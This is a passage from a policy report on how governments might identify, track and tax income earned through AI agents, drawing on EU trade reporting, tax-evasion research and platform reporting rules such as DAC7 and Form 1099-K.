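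Software has traded shares for decades, and EU law already requires investment firms to identify it in reports to the authorities. Since January 2018, these firms have had to report each trade in most financial instruments to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report has 65 fields, including the firm's Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code from a global public register, and the client's LEI if the client is a company. A firm may not trade for such a client until the client has an LEI, so even companies unfamiliar with LEIs soon got them.

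Two fields show which person or algorithm within the firm made the investment decision and which decided how to carry it out. For a human, the firm enters a national identification number. For an algorithm, it enters a code of its own, up to 50 characters long. The code must be unique to that algorithm, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it. If a trader and an algorithm both took part, the firm decides which was mainly responsible, using criteria it set beforehand. The algorithm's code never replaces the firm's LEI, so a legal person is always answerable for the trade.

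Firms have made many mistakes in their reports under these rules and the simpler ones before them. In 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined UBS £27.6 million for errors in 135.8 million reports and Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for errors in 220.2 million. Each firm's errors spanned almost ten years. In 2025 the FCA fined a much smaller firm, Sigma Broking, £1.1 million because a system it set up incorrectly in 2018 had misreported or missed 924,584 trades. The FCA's reviews of data quality have also found wrong client identifiers, prices in pence instead of pounds, and times that were wrong by an hour in summer.

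Algorithm codes are particularly hard to check. A regulator's computer can look up an LEI in the public register, but firms invent their own algorithm codes, so the computer can check only a code's length and characters. A firm that gave two strategies the same code would pass this check. Agent identifiers would have the same weakness if each principal made up its own, which is a good reason to have an outside body issue them.

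Supervisors use the reports mainly to detect insider dealing and market manipulation. They can list everyone who bought a company's shares in the week before a takeover bid, or collect one algorithm's trades across several exchanges. Tax authorities have found the data harder to get. After traders used share deals around dividend dates to claim refunds of tax that nobody had paid, the European Securities and Markets Authority reported in 2020 that legal restrictions kept some securities regulators from passing information to tax authorities, and recommended removing the restrictions. Tax authorities could also be unable to use a log of agents' trades if the law that created it did not say who may read it.

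The system also depends on firms having a licence they can lose. It is expensive even for them. In November 2025 the FCA proposed cutting the 65 fields to 52, as part of changes it expected to save firms more than £100 million a year. A sole trader with an agent has no compliance department, so any duty would have to be very simple or fall on the marketplace or the payment firm instead.

### How much detail to keep

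An agent's host can log one entry per session, one per tool call, or every message the agent sends and receives. One entry per sale is enough for a tax inspector, but a court would need the messages to learn that a battery seller had told his agent not to test the stock.

Storage costs hardly affect the choice as long as the log is text. Sharif puts the size of an entry at no more than about two kilobytes. One entry for each of the translator's 8,000 jobs would take 16 megabytes a year, and thirty entries a job would take 480 megabytes. Keeping every message in full might take a few gigabytes, which costs a euro or two a year to store. Even the 165 million tiny x402 payments, at six entries each, would take about two terabytes and fit on one hard disk. Storage costs matter more for screenshots, because an agent that shops through ordinary web pages and saves a picture of every step could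 easily produce 20 megabytes per purchase.

Collecting the records in one place, checking them and protecting them costs far more. The US Consolidated Audit Trail, which records every order for shares and every completed trade, had a budget of roughly $250 million for 2025. In February of that year, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring brokers to add individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth, largely because of the harm that a theft of the database would cause.

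Agents' logs can reveal more than a list of share trades. The translator's customers, for example, may send medical letters or employment contracts. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that the trace number linking the records also lets others link a person's activities across every service the agent used. Registering only a hash still reveals that something happened at a particular time. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using separate identifiers for each service, encryption that only a chosen auditor can undo, and a meaningless code in place of the list of earlier parties when a record leaves a company.

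Keeping the two kinds of detail apart would make sense. The principal would keep one plain entry per sale, with the order number, date, price and parties, for as long as tax law requires. For purchases of a cent or two, a daily total for each supplier would be enough. The host would store the encrypted calls and messages until the usual time limit for claims had passed, and release them only for a particular dispute.

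### Dividing income between people and software

The AI tax proposed in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) would need far more detail than this. A Factor-Origin Ledger would divide the value of each task between human labour, AI services, robots, data and other capital, using weights that add up to one. A new levy on the share produced by AI and robots would be higher for firms that replace workers and lower for those that retrain them.

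Their example is a delivery firm that has replaced 70 of its 100 workers and adds $1 million of value in a month. They assign 30% of that value to people, 25% to AI, 30% to robots, 5% to data and 10% to other capital. AI and robots therefore account for $550,000, or $500,000 after deducting $50,000 of allowable costs. The firm pays 12.6% of that in tax, which is $63,000. The weights are only illustrative, but the tax depends heavily on them. If the firm persuaded the tax authority that AI and robots had contributed 45% instead of 55%, it would save $12,600 a month.

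Syed and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the weights, including the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the value each factor adds across every order in which the factors could be combined. The translator's €5 job, for example, used an AI model and the translator's own glossary. If customers would have paid €3 for the model's translation without the glossary, and nothing for the glossary alone, the model adds €3 when it comes first and €5 when it comes second. Its share is therefore €4, and the glossary's is €1. If customers would have paid only €1 without the glossary, the model's share falls to €3 and the glossary's rises to €2. Nobody knows which figure is right, because the job was never sold without the glossary. The translator would have to make such an estimate for 8,000 jobs. Syed and colleagues accept that the weights would be approximate and that firms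 would try to manipulate the categories. They propose simplified rules to limit the cost of compliance.

Taxing the principal doesn't require this division. The scheme itself makes the legal beneficiary of the agent's work the taxpayer, whatever the weights. The translator owes income tax on €28,000 whether the software did 10% of the work or 90%. If another party supplied part of the value, a price usually records that already, as the model provider's €9,000 does. The more useful part of the scheme is the activity passport, which would accompany the ledger and record each agent's identifier and legal owner. The passport could still mislead if the translator rents the agent, because the owner would then be the host.

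Dividing income matters only if the law taxes the parts differently, as this levy would. Some countries already tax income from work and income from capital at different rates, and they separate the two with a simple formula. Finland normally treats a sole trader's profit as capital income up to 20% of the business's net assets, and the rest as earnings. A translator with €28,000 of profit, €3,000 of equipment and no debts would have €600 of capital income and €27,400 of earnings, and the tax office would not need logs to calculate this.

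## What third-party reporting does to tax compliance

People can keep good records of their income and still not declare it. The translator could log all 8,000 jobs and leave the €5,000 of stablecoin sales off the tax return. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s, and their evidence suggests that people mostly declare income that the tax authority can learn about from somebody else.

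### When hiding income pays

Suppose the translator pays tax at 30% and considers hiding €1,000 of income. This saves €300 if the tax authority never notices. If it does notice, the translator has to pay the €300 after all, plus a penalty. Let p be the chance of detection, and let the penalty be θ times the evaded tax. The average cost of hiding the income is then p × (1 + θ) × €300, which is less than the €300 saved whenever

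p < 1 / (1 + θ)

The threshold does not depend on the tax rate. If the penalty is half the evaded tax, θ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.67, so a taxpayer who cares only about money will evade unless the authority catches at least two evaders in three.

Audits alone fall far short of that, while computer matching of third-party reports can come much closer. But a report leads to detection only if the authority matches it to the right taxpayer and acts on the discrepancy. Ignoring other audits, p is the chance of a match multiplied by the chance of action. If the authority matches 90% of reports and acts on half of the discrepancies, p is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. Hiding the €1,000 would then cost the translator €202.50 on average and save €300, so evasion would still be profitable.

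Better identification alone would not change this. If every report carried the right TIN, p would rise only to 0.5. With 90% of reports matched, the authority would have to act on 74% of discrepancies to reach the threshold. Agent identifiers and registers can improve matching, but they do not give an understaffed authority more people to act on discrepancies.

This calculation assumes that the chance of detection, p, is the same however much the taxpayer hides. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) assume instead that hiding more makes detection likelier, so each extra hidden euro also endangers the euros already hidden. Hiding another euro is then profitable only while p is below 1 / ((1 + θ)(1 + ε)), where ε is the percentage by which the chance of detection rises when the hidden amount grows by 1%. With θ at 0.5 and ε at 1, the threshold falls to 0.33,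 so a 0.45 chance of detection would stop the translator from hiding any more.

The risk of being caught rises very steeply once a taxpayer hides income that third parties have reported. If the marketplace and the card processor report €35,000 of the translator's sales, hiding any of that is dangerous, while hiding the €5,000 in stablecoins is fairly safe. The model therefore predicts that the translator will declare €35,000 of sales.

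### What auditors found in Denmark and the United States

Kleven, Knudsen and their co-authors tested the model with the Danish tax authority, on a sample of 25,020 employees and 17,764 self-employed people. The authority randomly chose half the sample and checked every item on their 2006 tax returns without warning them. It did not audit the other half, even where a return looked suspicious. The audits took up 21% of its auditing resources for the year.

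The auditors found that people had left out 0.3% of the income that third parties reported and 37% of the income that nobody else reported. The 37% is a share of net self-reported income, which is a very small base because gains and losses almost cancel out. If only positive amounts are counted, the share is 15.8%. All three rates are minimums because auditors cannot find everything. Self-reported income was about 5% of all income but accounted for 87% of the evasion that the auditors detected.

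The results for self-employed people bear most directly on the owners of agents. Self-employed people had left out 11.6% of the self-employment income that only they were responsible for reporting, but just 0.9% of the income that a third party also reported, such as a firm's payments to a contractor. So self-employment by itself does not seem to make people dishonest. Withholding appears to matter less than reporting. The evasion rate was 2.1% where third parties reported income without withholding tax, and 0.2% where they did both.

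Third-party reporting was not assigned at random, so these comparisons cannot prove that it caused the honesty. A second stage of the experiment gives better evidence. In 2008, before the filing deadline, the authority randomly assigned employees to receive a letter promising an audit, a letter giving a 50% chance of one, or no letter. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), the published version of the study, reports that the letters and the earlier audits affected how much self-reported income people declared but had no effect on third-party reported income. The model predicts this, because the threat of an audit adds little when detection is already almost certain. However, the authority did not send the letters to self-employed people.

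The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American federal tax authority, also audits a random sample of returns and groups income by how much third parties report about it. Its latest full estimates, in the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022), show the same pattern:

| What third parties do | Examples | Income misreported | Tax lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
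| Report it and withhold tax | Wages | 1% | $7 billion |
| Report most of it | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $15 billion |
| Report some of it | Partnership income, capital gains | 15% | $43 billion |
| Report little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, rents, farming | 55% | $126 billion |

Sole traders misreported 57% of their income, which accounts for $80 billion of the loss. Income here means profit, so the 57% includes overstated costs as well as unreported sales.

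These estimates describe taxpayers of a decade ago, before AI agents could trade. The IRS (2024) has since projected that Americans failed to pay $696 billion of tax on time for 2022, but it assumed that they behaved much as they had in 2014–2016. An update was due in autumn 2025 but had not been published by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The $606 billion is what remains unpaid after late payments and enforcement.

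The figure for sole traders also depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Auditors differ in how much they find, so the IRS estimates what its best examiner would have found on every return. *Tax Gap* (2024), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that this adjustment raised the estimated tax lost on sole traders' income from $34 billion to $80 billion, and that the IRS had not investigated why its auditors miss so much. The true loss could be well below $80 billion, or above it. But even $34 billion is nearly five times the adjusted loss on wages, a far larger source of income. Before any adjustment, auditors found that about 65% of sole traders had declared too little, by an average of about $13,500.

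Reports help human auditors as well as computers. In 1976 the IRS had its auditors work without information returns and later compared their findings with those returns. Of the undeclared income that appeared on information returns, the auditors had missed $2.28 for every dollar they found. An inspector who visits the translator without a report from the marketplace might do no better.

### Reports about a business's sales

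Most owners of agents that trade will count as businesses, and a business can hide sales or invent costs. VAT gives tax authorities some help in detecting hidden sales. A business that buys something can deduct the VAT on it, so it wants an invoice, and the invoice is evidence against a seller who later hides the sale. A family cannot deduct VAT, so it has little reason to ask for an invoice.

Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested the value of this paper trail in two randomised experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean firms. In one, according to the research network J-PAL, the tax authority wrote to 102,031 firms to warn them that it was monitoring them and might audit them. Other firms received a letter about how many Chileans pay their taxes. The warning had less effect on sales with a paper trail, which suggests that firms were already declaring more of those.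 Pomeranz also found that enforcement spread up the supply chain, because a firm that starts declaring its sales properly wants invoices from its suppliers to set against them. The experiments did not involve AI agents, but if agents' business customers behave similarly, we can infer that the translator will declare a larger share of sales to companies than of sales to private people.

Private customers will also ask for receipts if someone pays them to. In *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (2019), Joana Naritomi studied a programme in São Paulo that gave shoppers a tax rebate and lottery tickets for receipts with their taxpayer number on them. Shoppers could check online whether the shop had reported the sale, and complain if it had not. Naritomi compared retailers with wholesalers, which were much less affected, and found that the programme raised retailers' reported sales by at least 21% over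 four years. Retailers also reported higher costs, but tax revenue still rose by 9.3% after the state paid the rewards.

Since 2011, companies that process card payments in the United States have had to report each business's card receipts to the IRS. Joel Slemrod, Brett Collins and colleagues examined the effect on sole traders in *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (2017). Some traders began to declare receipts that equalled or slightly exceeded the card total. Traders whose declared receipts were close to their card receipts increased the amount they declared by up to 24%, but they also claimed more expenses, which offset much of the increase. Traders may thus use a partial report to work out how little they can safely declare. For example, a translator who knows that the tax authority has a figure of €35,000 can declare exactly that, even if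 she earned more.

Ecuador provides the clearest warning that firms can offset higher reported revenue by claiming higher costs. Its tax authority compared firms' tax returns with third-party data and wrote to thousands of firms whose declared revenue looked too low. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that firms that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, and tended to match the authority's figure when the letter gave one. But for every extra dollar of revenue, they also claimed 96 cents of extra costs, often in categories that are hard to check, such as "other administrative costs".

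Suppose the translator responded in the same way to a new report of €10,000 in card sales. Declared sales would rise by €10,000 and declared costs by €9,600, leaving €400 of extra profit. At a 30% tax rate, the state would collect €120 in extra tax instead of €3,000. The translator could probably find plausible costs, because agents buy many small services that leave nothing to inspect. A tax inspector can ask to see a van, but the only evidence that an agent bought 600 proofreading jobs may be a list of payments to wallets.

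### Why large firms usually report truthfully

An employer could pay a worker €2,000 a month while both report only €1,000, and the two could share the tax saving. Their reports would still agree. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015), by three of the economists behind the Danish experiment, offers an explanation of why such collusion is rare in large firms.

A large firm needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees see them. Any of these employees might reveal the true figures to the tax authority, perhaps because of a quarrel with the boss, a bad conscience or a simple mistake. If each of N employees has a chance ε of doing so, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them will is

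1 − (1 − ε)^N

(This ε is not the one in the detection formula.) If each person has a 2% chance of exposing the evasion, the chance of exposure is 87% in a firm of 100 people but only 4% in a firm of two. If the penalty is half the evaded tax, the chance of exposure has to reach 67% to make evasion unprofitable, which takes a firm of 55 people.

Rewards for informants can lower the number of employees at which collusion to evade tax breaks down. Suppose the tax authority pays an informant 10% of what it recovers from the firm. If ten employees share the gains from evasion equally, each already gets 10%, so none gains by informing. With eleven employees, each person's share is smaller than the reward, and the collusion breaks down. In the model, evasion cannot last in a firm with more than 1/δ employees, where δ is the informant's share of the recovered money.

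A firm can protect itself by letting only a few people know about its tax evasion. Kleven and colleagues show that if only the participants know, the firm would limit their number and choose its highest earners, who have the most tax to save. Evasion could then survive in a large firm, but would cover a smaller share of total pay as the firm grew.

The evidence fits the argument without proving it. Randomised audits of Danish firms found that evasion fell sharply with the number of employees, and research in Mexico found that third-party enforcement of payroll taxes works better in larger firms. But large firms differ in other ways, such as having outside shareholders and professional accountants. The model also assumes that the authority always audits after a tip. If it acted on only half of its tips, the chance of detection could never exceed 50%, and with the penalty unchanged, a firm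 of any size could profit from evasion.

### One owner and many agents

Suppose the translator's business grows until it runs 300 copies of the agent. It might do the work of a company with dozens of employees, but only one person would know its true income, so N is 1 and the chance of exposure is 2%. Kleven and colleagues conclude that if the authority can detect evasion only after a tip, no system of rewards and penalties can produce an honest return from a business whose income only one person knows. Their conclusion is about one-person firms in general, so applying it to agents is an inference, but a fairly direct one.

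The agents might conceivably report their owner themselves. If each of the 300 copies had an independent 2% chance of exposing a false return, there would be a 99.8% chance that at least one would do so. But copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to make similar choices, so the chance that any of them exposes the return might be little higher than for a single copy. The owner can also replace an agent that objects, or keep the tax return away from all of them. Lawmakers would need evidence about how agents behave under such pressure before relying on them to report their principals.

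Customers also know something about the business, even if each knows about only one €5 job. Their agents could make a programme like São Paulo's much easier for them to join, because software can request, check and file 1,000 receipts on a customer's behalf. But an agent told to find the lowest price might just as readily accept a 10% discount for a sale without a receipt. The outcome would probably depend on the agent's instructions and on whether the reward exceeds the discount.

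The problem gets worse when the same person owns both sides of a transaction. Reports from a buyer and a seller are useful because the two have conflicting interests. The buyer wants the full price on the invoice to deduct it, and the seller would rather show less. But suppose the translator pays tax at 40% and also owns a company that pays 10%. The translator's agent pays the company's agent €3,000 for proofreading that is never done. The translator's tax falls by €1,200 and the company's rises by €300, so the translator is €900 better off overall. Both sides report the same €3,000, so matching the reports reveals no discrepancy.

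Two human traders can also run this scheme, but they have to trust each other, and either might later inform on the other. An owner with two agents doesn't need anyone else's help. The tax authority can challenge the price only if it learns that both agents have the same owner, so a reliable binding of agents to their owners would help more here than another report of the payment.

Agents could also move income out of the top row of the IRS table. Kleven and colleagues point out that firms already contract out services such as cleaning to small providers, which can evade tax more easily and therefore charge less. Agents make it easier for people to provide such services alone. The authorities could lose a lot of tax from this shift even if nobody became less honest. If $1 billion of American wages became sole traders' profits, and each type of income was misreported at its average rate, the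 misreported amount would rise from about $10 million to about $570 million. This is a rough illustration, because people who leave a job may be more honest than existing sole traders, and a platform may report some of their sales.

In the 14 rich countries that Kleven and colleagues examined, governments typically collected less than 10% of national income in tax until about a century ago and now collect 35–50%. All of the growth came from taxes that rely on third-party information, such as income tax and VAT. Kleven and colleagues attribute this largely to the growth of firms. A return to very small firms would weaken third-party reporting, and this history gives some reason to take that risk seriously.

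### Five tests for whoever reports an agent's income

None of these experiments involved AI agents. Studies of platform sellers and cryptocurrency owners are more relevant, but they mostly cover people who sell or invest for themselves. Still, the evidence supports five tests for any proposal to have third parties report agents' income.

The reporter has to be independent of the taxpayer. The Chilean experiments and the Danish audits support this well, although the explanation for why large firms stay honest is still partly theoretical. A large marketplace should meet this requirement, because it has many employees and would risk a great deal by helping one seller hide €5,000. A host that the principal owns would not meet it, and neither would an agent reporting on itself. Small hosts are doubtful, because a host with two employees and 40 clients could attract business by leaving some of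 its clients' income out of its reports.

The reporter also needs the taxpayer's TIN, and an agent identifier is enough only if someone can convert it into a TIN. Denmark can pre-fill tax returns with third-party figures because the reports identify the taxpayer. None of the experiments varied the quality of identification, so its importance is inferred from the arithmetic of matching rather than measured. If a fifth of reports had no usable TIN, the authority would have to act on 83% of the remaining discrepancies to deter someone who faces a 50% penalty.

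The third party must also be able to see how much the agent sells. A card processor can see this, but a model provider can only roughly estimate sales from its bills. The reported amount must cover most of the business too. The American and Ecuadorian results suggest that traders will declare up to the reported figure and may well stop there, so if an agent sells through three channels and only one is reported, sales through the other two could stay hidden.

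Third parties have to report a business's costs as well as its revenue, though the same party need not report both. The findings from Ecuador and the United States directly support this requirement, and it is the one that proposals for agents are most likely to overlook. The model provider could confirm the €9,000 that the translator paid it, three-quarters of the business's costs, which would leave only the €3,000 paid to other people's agents in doubt. Large providers are well suited to this because they already have the invoices and have no reason to exaggerate them.

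A state can avoid some of the problem by taxing sales instead of profit. Kleven and colleagues cite evidence from Pakistan that a turnover tax is a useful backstop for this reason, although it distorts production. At 3%, the translator would pay €1,200 on sales of €40,000, and so would a battery reseller with the same sales but only €2,000 of profit. The tax would take 60% of the reseller's profit and about 4% of the translator's.

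Finally, the tax authority has to use the reports it receives. Reports can change behaviour for a while even if few are read, because taxpayers do not know how many are. If people learn that a discrepancy rarely brings a letter, the chance of action falls and so does p. The United States shows how this could happen. The GAO found that audit rates fell at every income level for tax years 2010 to 2019, which IRS officials attributed mainly to the loss of staff. The GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) estimated that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year and found that the IRS had no strategy against it.

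Principals who file no tax return are a particular difficulty, because the computer has no declaration to compare with the report. A person who lets an agent sell things on the side may never think of it as a business, and so may not file. The IRS estimated the tax lost to late filing and non-filing at $63 billion for 2022. Cohn (2026), in *IRS plans to take action against nonfilers of tax returns*, reports that the agency is planning a further crackdown because its earlier efforts did not do enough. A tax authority would need to send non-filers a first letter automatically and have enough staff to deal with those who ignore it.

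Regular random audits would show whether any of this was working. They are expensive, and the American sample has shrunk from about 14,000 returns a year to an expected 4,000, according to GAO. A sample of that size might include only a handful of people who earn money through agents. Johnson argues in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the missing IRS estimates already make it harder to judge recent changes in tax law and staffing. A government that introduces reporting for agents could audit a separate random sample of their principals before and after the duty begins. It would then have direct evidence on agents and would not have to rely on evidence from Danish employees and Chilean firms.

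## Reporting and tax collection by platforms

Large marketplaces are well placed to report what agents earn, and more than 30 countries already require marketplaces to report on their sellers. But governments wrote these rules for human hosts, drivers and traders, and the translator's marketplace may not have to report the €25,000 that the agent earned there.

### How DAC7 works

The Council of the EU's *Directive 2021/514* (2021), known as DAC7, has set the EU's rules since January 2023. It defines a platform as software that connects sellers with other users so that the sellers can supply them. Software that only processes payments, carries listings or advertisements, or redirects people to a platform does not count. The platform operator, which is the company that contracts with sellers to let them use the platform, files the reports. The rules apply to sellers who rent out property or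 vehicles, sell goods, or provide personal services.

A report reaches the seller's tax authority in five steps:

1. The operator collects each seller's name, address, TIN and any VAT number, with a date of birth for individuals and a registration number for companies.
2. It checks these details against its own records and any free government service for validating the numbers. It has to ask for a passport or similar proof only if a tax authority has queried that seller.
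3. If a seller ignores two reminders and 60 days have passed, the operator closes the account or stops paying the seller until the details arrive.
4. By 31 January, the operator reports how much it paid the seller in each quarter of the previous year, for how many sales, and what fees it kept. The seller gets a copy.
5. The tax authority that receives the report passes it on within a month to the country where the seller lives.

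An operator reports to only one member state, even if it has sellers in all 27. An operator outside the EU must register in one member state too, unless its own country collects the same information and shares it.

Some of the smaller rules suit agents well. If the money goes to an account in somebody else's name, the operator must report that name if it knows it, which could expose a student who registered as the seller for the man in Porto. Operators must also report cryptocurrency payments, with their value converted into ordinary money, so stablecoin payments through a marketplace are covered. The report also includes the marketplace's fees, which are one of the seller's costs. For example, a marketplace that keeps €2 of a €20 sale reports €18 paid and €2 in fees.

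DAC7 is much less useful to the customer with the burnt garage, because official secrecy covers the reports. The EU's Digital Services Act is more useful to that customer. It separately requires online marketplaces to make sure their traders are traceable, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026) notes. Larger marketplaces must show customers a trader's name and address.

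Countries outside the EU can adopt the OECD's *Model Rules for Reporting by Platform Operators*, which work similarly. They cover accommodation, transport and personal services, and Bloomberg Tax notes that the OECD later added the sale of goods as an option. According to FM magazine's *The OECD's new reporting framework for the gig economy*, the rules bind only countries that adopt them.

### Thresholds in Europe, the United States and Britain

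DAC7 has no minimum for services, so a platform operator must report even a single €5 job. The operator can leave out a seller of goods only if it handled fewer than 30 sales for them and paid them no more than €2,000 in the year.

The American equivalent is Form 1099-K, which Congress created in 2008. Card processors use it to report payments from the first dollar, but marketplaces and payment apps report a seller only if the seller receives more than 200 payments totaling more than $20,000. They therefore don't report a consultant who earns $75,000 from 150 jobs or an agent that sells 8,000 jobs at $2 each.

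In 2021 Congress lowered the reporting threshold to $600, with no minimum number of payments. Its tax staff expected the change to raise about $8.4 billion over ten years. The change was unpopular, partly because people feared getting tax forms for selling used furniture at a loss. The IRS postponed it twice and then planned to phase it in, starting with a $5,000 threshold for 2024. In July 2025 Congress restored the old threshold retroactively, so the $600 rule never took effect nationally. A few states, including Massachusetts and Vermont, still require platforms to report payments totaling $600 or more.

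Britain adopted the OECD rules, including the option on goods, from January 2024, and platforms filed their first reports a year later. The threshold for goods is the same as in DAC7. The European Commission has accepted that Britain, Canada and New Zealand collect equivalent information, so platforms there can report to their own tax authorities. But not every member state has activated its exchange with those three countries, according to KPMG's *European Commission issues DAC recast proposal* (2026). A British marketplace's report on a seller in one of those states may therefore not reach the seller's tax authority.

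All these thresholds apply to each platform separately, which matters more for agents than for people. Running a shop on three marketplaces used to mean three times the work, so most small traders didn't do it. An agent can list the same services on all three and earn $15,000 on each without any of them filing a Form 1099-K. This can happen even if the owner doesn't intend it, because an agent told to find as many customers as possible would probably sell on several platforms.

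### What the reports have achieved

There is still little evidence on DAC7. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) has no statistics on platform reports and no estimate of the extra tax, because it covers 2018 to 2023 and member states first exchanged the reports in February 2024. Better figures should follow, since a 2025 regulation requires member states to send the Commission data on the reports by 1 April each year (VATupdate, 2025).

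For older exchanges, such as those of data on wages and bank accounts, the evaluation found that tax authorities could not match 5% to 15% of the records to a taxpayer. Officials had to sort these out by hand or ask the other country for help. Platform reports could well be harder to match, because a marketplace may rely on what a seller typed into a form, whereas banks have checked their customers' identities for decades. The evaluation also found that authorities were using more of the data but not effectively monitoring or publishing the results.

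The volume of reports is certainly large. The Commission expects a higher threshold for goods to remove more than 10 million private sellers from the reports, according to *Questions and answers on the tax simplification package*. If even 5% of 10 million records failed to match, officials would have 500,000 to check. Many of those sellers probably owed no tax, because people rarely make a profit on their old clothes.

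Denmark tried platform reporting before the EU did. In 2018 Airbnb agreed to report its Danish hosts' rental income to the tax authority. To encourage hosts to accept this, Denmark let those who rented through a reporting platform earn about 28,000 kroner a year tax-free, compared with 11,000 for other hosts. Garz and Schneider's *Data Sharing and Tax Enforcement* (2023) uses the agreement to study how short-term rentals respond when the tax authority can see the income. Because its data come from the rental market rather than tax returns, it can show how hosts changed what they offered and charged, but not how much income they declared. The larger allowance also makes it hard to separate the effect of the reporting from the effect of the tax break.

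American research shows that what platforms report depends heavily on the reporting threshold. *Is Gig Work Replacing Traditional Employment?* (Collins, Garin and colleagues, 2019) used tax records and found that online platforms accounted for almost all the growth in freelance work between 2013 and 2016, mostly as a small addition to other income. Many of these jobs did not appear in self-employment tax records, but this is not a measure of evasion, because some workers may have earned too little after expenses to owe that tax. Later work by Garin and others had to deal with missing tax forms, because some large platforms had stopped sending them to workers below the $20,000 threshold. The forms would also miss most people who earn a little on the side through an AI agent.

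None of these studies compares declared income before and after DAC7, and none covers AI agents. The Danish and American audit results still give good reason to expect that people declare more income when platforms report it, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### The proposed recast

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed merging DAC7 and eight related directives into one text. Under the proposal, platforms would not report sellers of goods who made up to €3,000 on the platform, however many sales they made. An agent that sold €2,900 of goods on each of ten marketplaces would take in €29,000 without appearing in any report.

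The European Commission estimates that DAC7 costs around €452 million a year. In its question-and-answer document, it says the new threshold would save platforms €678 million, so the two estimates must cover different periods or use different methods. Neither includes the tax that the reports bring in, which is needed to judge whether the cost is worthwhile.

A proposed tool for checking tax identification numbers (TINs) would help more with tracing. It would confirm that a number belongs to the named person or report that it found no match. Tax authorities would have to use the tool, but it would be optional for platforms. A platform that used it would need to report only the seller's name and TIN. Setting it up would cost member states €15–25 million, and the Commission expects it to save up to about €70 million a year in corrections. It could in principle also check the TIN behind an agent's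 credential, if a later law let registries use it.

The proposal also covers sellers who let others sell through their account. KPMG explains that these "intermediary sellers" could count as platform operators, with lighter duties. Currently, if an agent host sells for 3,000 clients through one marketplace account, the marketplace reports a single total for the host. Under the proposal, the host might have to report what each client received.

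Two exemptions would weaken that fix. An operator could opt out if it received less than €50,000 a year in return for facilitating sales. If that threshold covers only the operator's own fees, a host that charged 10% could handle almost €500,000 of its clients' sales a year without reporting them. Operators would also no longer report sellers in their own group. The Commission considers such sales low-risk, but an operator is least independent of a seller that has the same owner.

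The proposal needs all 27 governments to agree. Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, wants a political deal by the end of 2026. *The DAC Recast* (2026), by the law firm Matheson, calls that target ambitious. The new platform rules would apply from January 2028.

### Work that no individual performs

DAC7 defines a personal service as "time- or task-based work performed by one or more individuals" at a user's request, whether they work for themselves or for a company. An agent is not an individual, so on a literal reading, a translation that an agent produced alone is not a personal service. It does not count as goods either, because the directive limits goods to tangible property. The marketplace would then not have to report any of the translator's €25,000.

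One could reasonably reply that the translator performs a service with an agent, just as a photographer performs one with a camera. The directive's preamble also states that the reports should give tax authorities comprehensive information, whatever the seller's legal nature. This argument is convincing if the translator checks every text before delivery, but much weaker for 8,000 jobs that the translator never saw. A court might also hesitate to penalise a marketplace for following the directive's wording.

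The marketplace usually can't tell whether a person or software did the work. It sees a finished translation, for example, but not how much of it a human wrote. Sellers who don't want to be reported could claim that software does all the work, and some of those claims would be true. A cautious marketplace might report every seller, but data protection law requires it to have a legal basis for sending personal data to the state.

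The OECD and British rules use a similar definition and so have the same gap. None of the changes to DAC7 that KPMG lists would close it. Legislators could close it by extending the definition to cover work performed by individuals "or by software acting for a seller". They would have to decide whether to include ordinary software subscriptions, which DAC7 leaves out.

This difficulty does not arise with goods, because the man in Porto is the seller of the batteries even if an agent wrote the advertisements, set the prices and answered the customers. A marketplace that paid him €6,000 for 20 batteries would have to report him. Form 1099-K does not have this problem even for services, because it covers payments for goods or services regardless of who or what did the work.

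### When a shopping assistant is a platform

A shopping assistant works for the buyer, and DAC7 requires reports only about sellers. But an assistant that millions of people use may come to resemble a marketplace, especially if shops sign up to appear in it.

Whether an AI shopping assistant is a platform under DAC7 depends mostly on whether its operator has a contract with the sellers. An assistant is probably a platform if its operator enrols shops, shows their products and takes the orders. If the assistant instead fills in the order form on any shop's website, its operator has no contract with the shop and probably isn't a platform operator, however many purchases the assistant makes. DAC7 expressly excludes assistants that only send buyers to a marketplace.

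The recast would clarify the first case. It mentions operators that list or offer products for sellers and those that collect buyers' money. It would exclude companies that only process payments and have no independent knowledge of the sale.

Tax authorities lose little information when an assistant falls outside DAC7 but buys through a marketplace, because the marketplace reports the seller anyway. They lose more when the assistant buys directly from a small trader's website. If both the assistant and the marketplace count as platforms, one of them doesn't have to report if it can prove that the other did.

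### Making the platform owe the tax

A tax authority learns from a platform's report only that a seller may owe tax. A stronger measure is to make the platform itself liable for the sales tax or VAT, so that the authority can collect it without knowing who the seller is, let alone whose agent made the sale.

In the EU, when a platform is the deemed supplier, the law treats the seller as having sold the goods to the platform, usually without VAT, and the platform as having resold them to the customer. *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by Aleksandra Bal of the payment company Stripe, sets out how these rules might apply to AI agents. Stripe processes payments for agents' orders and sells tax software, so it has a commercial interest in how the rules apply, but the article mostly describes existing law.

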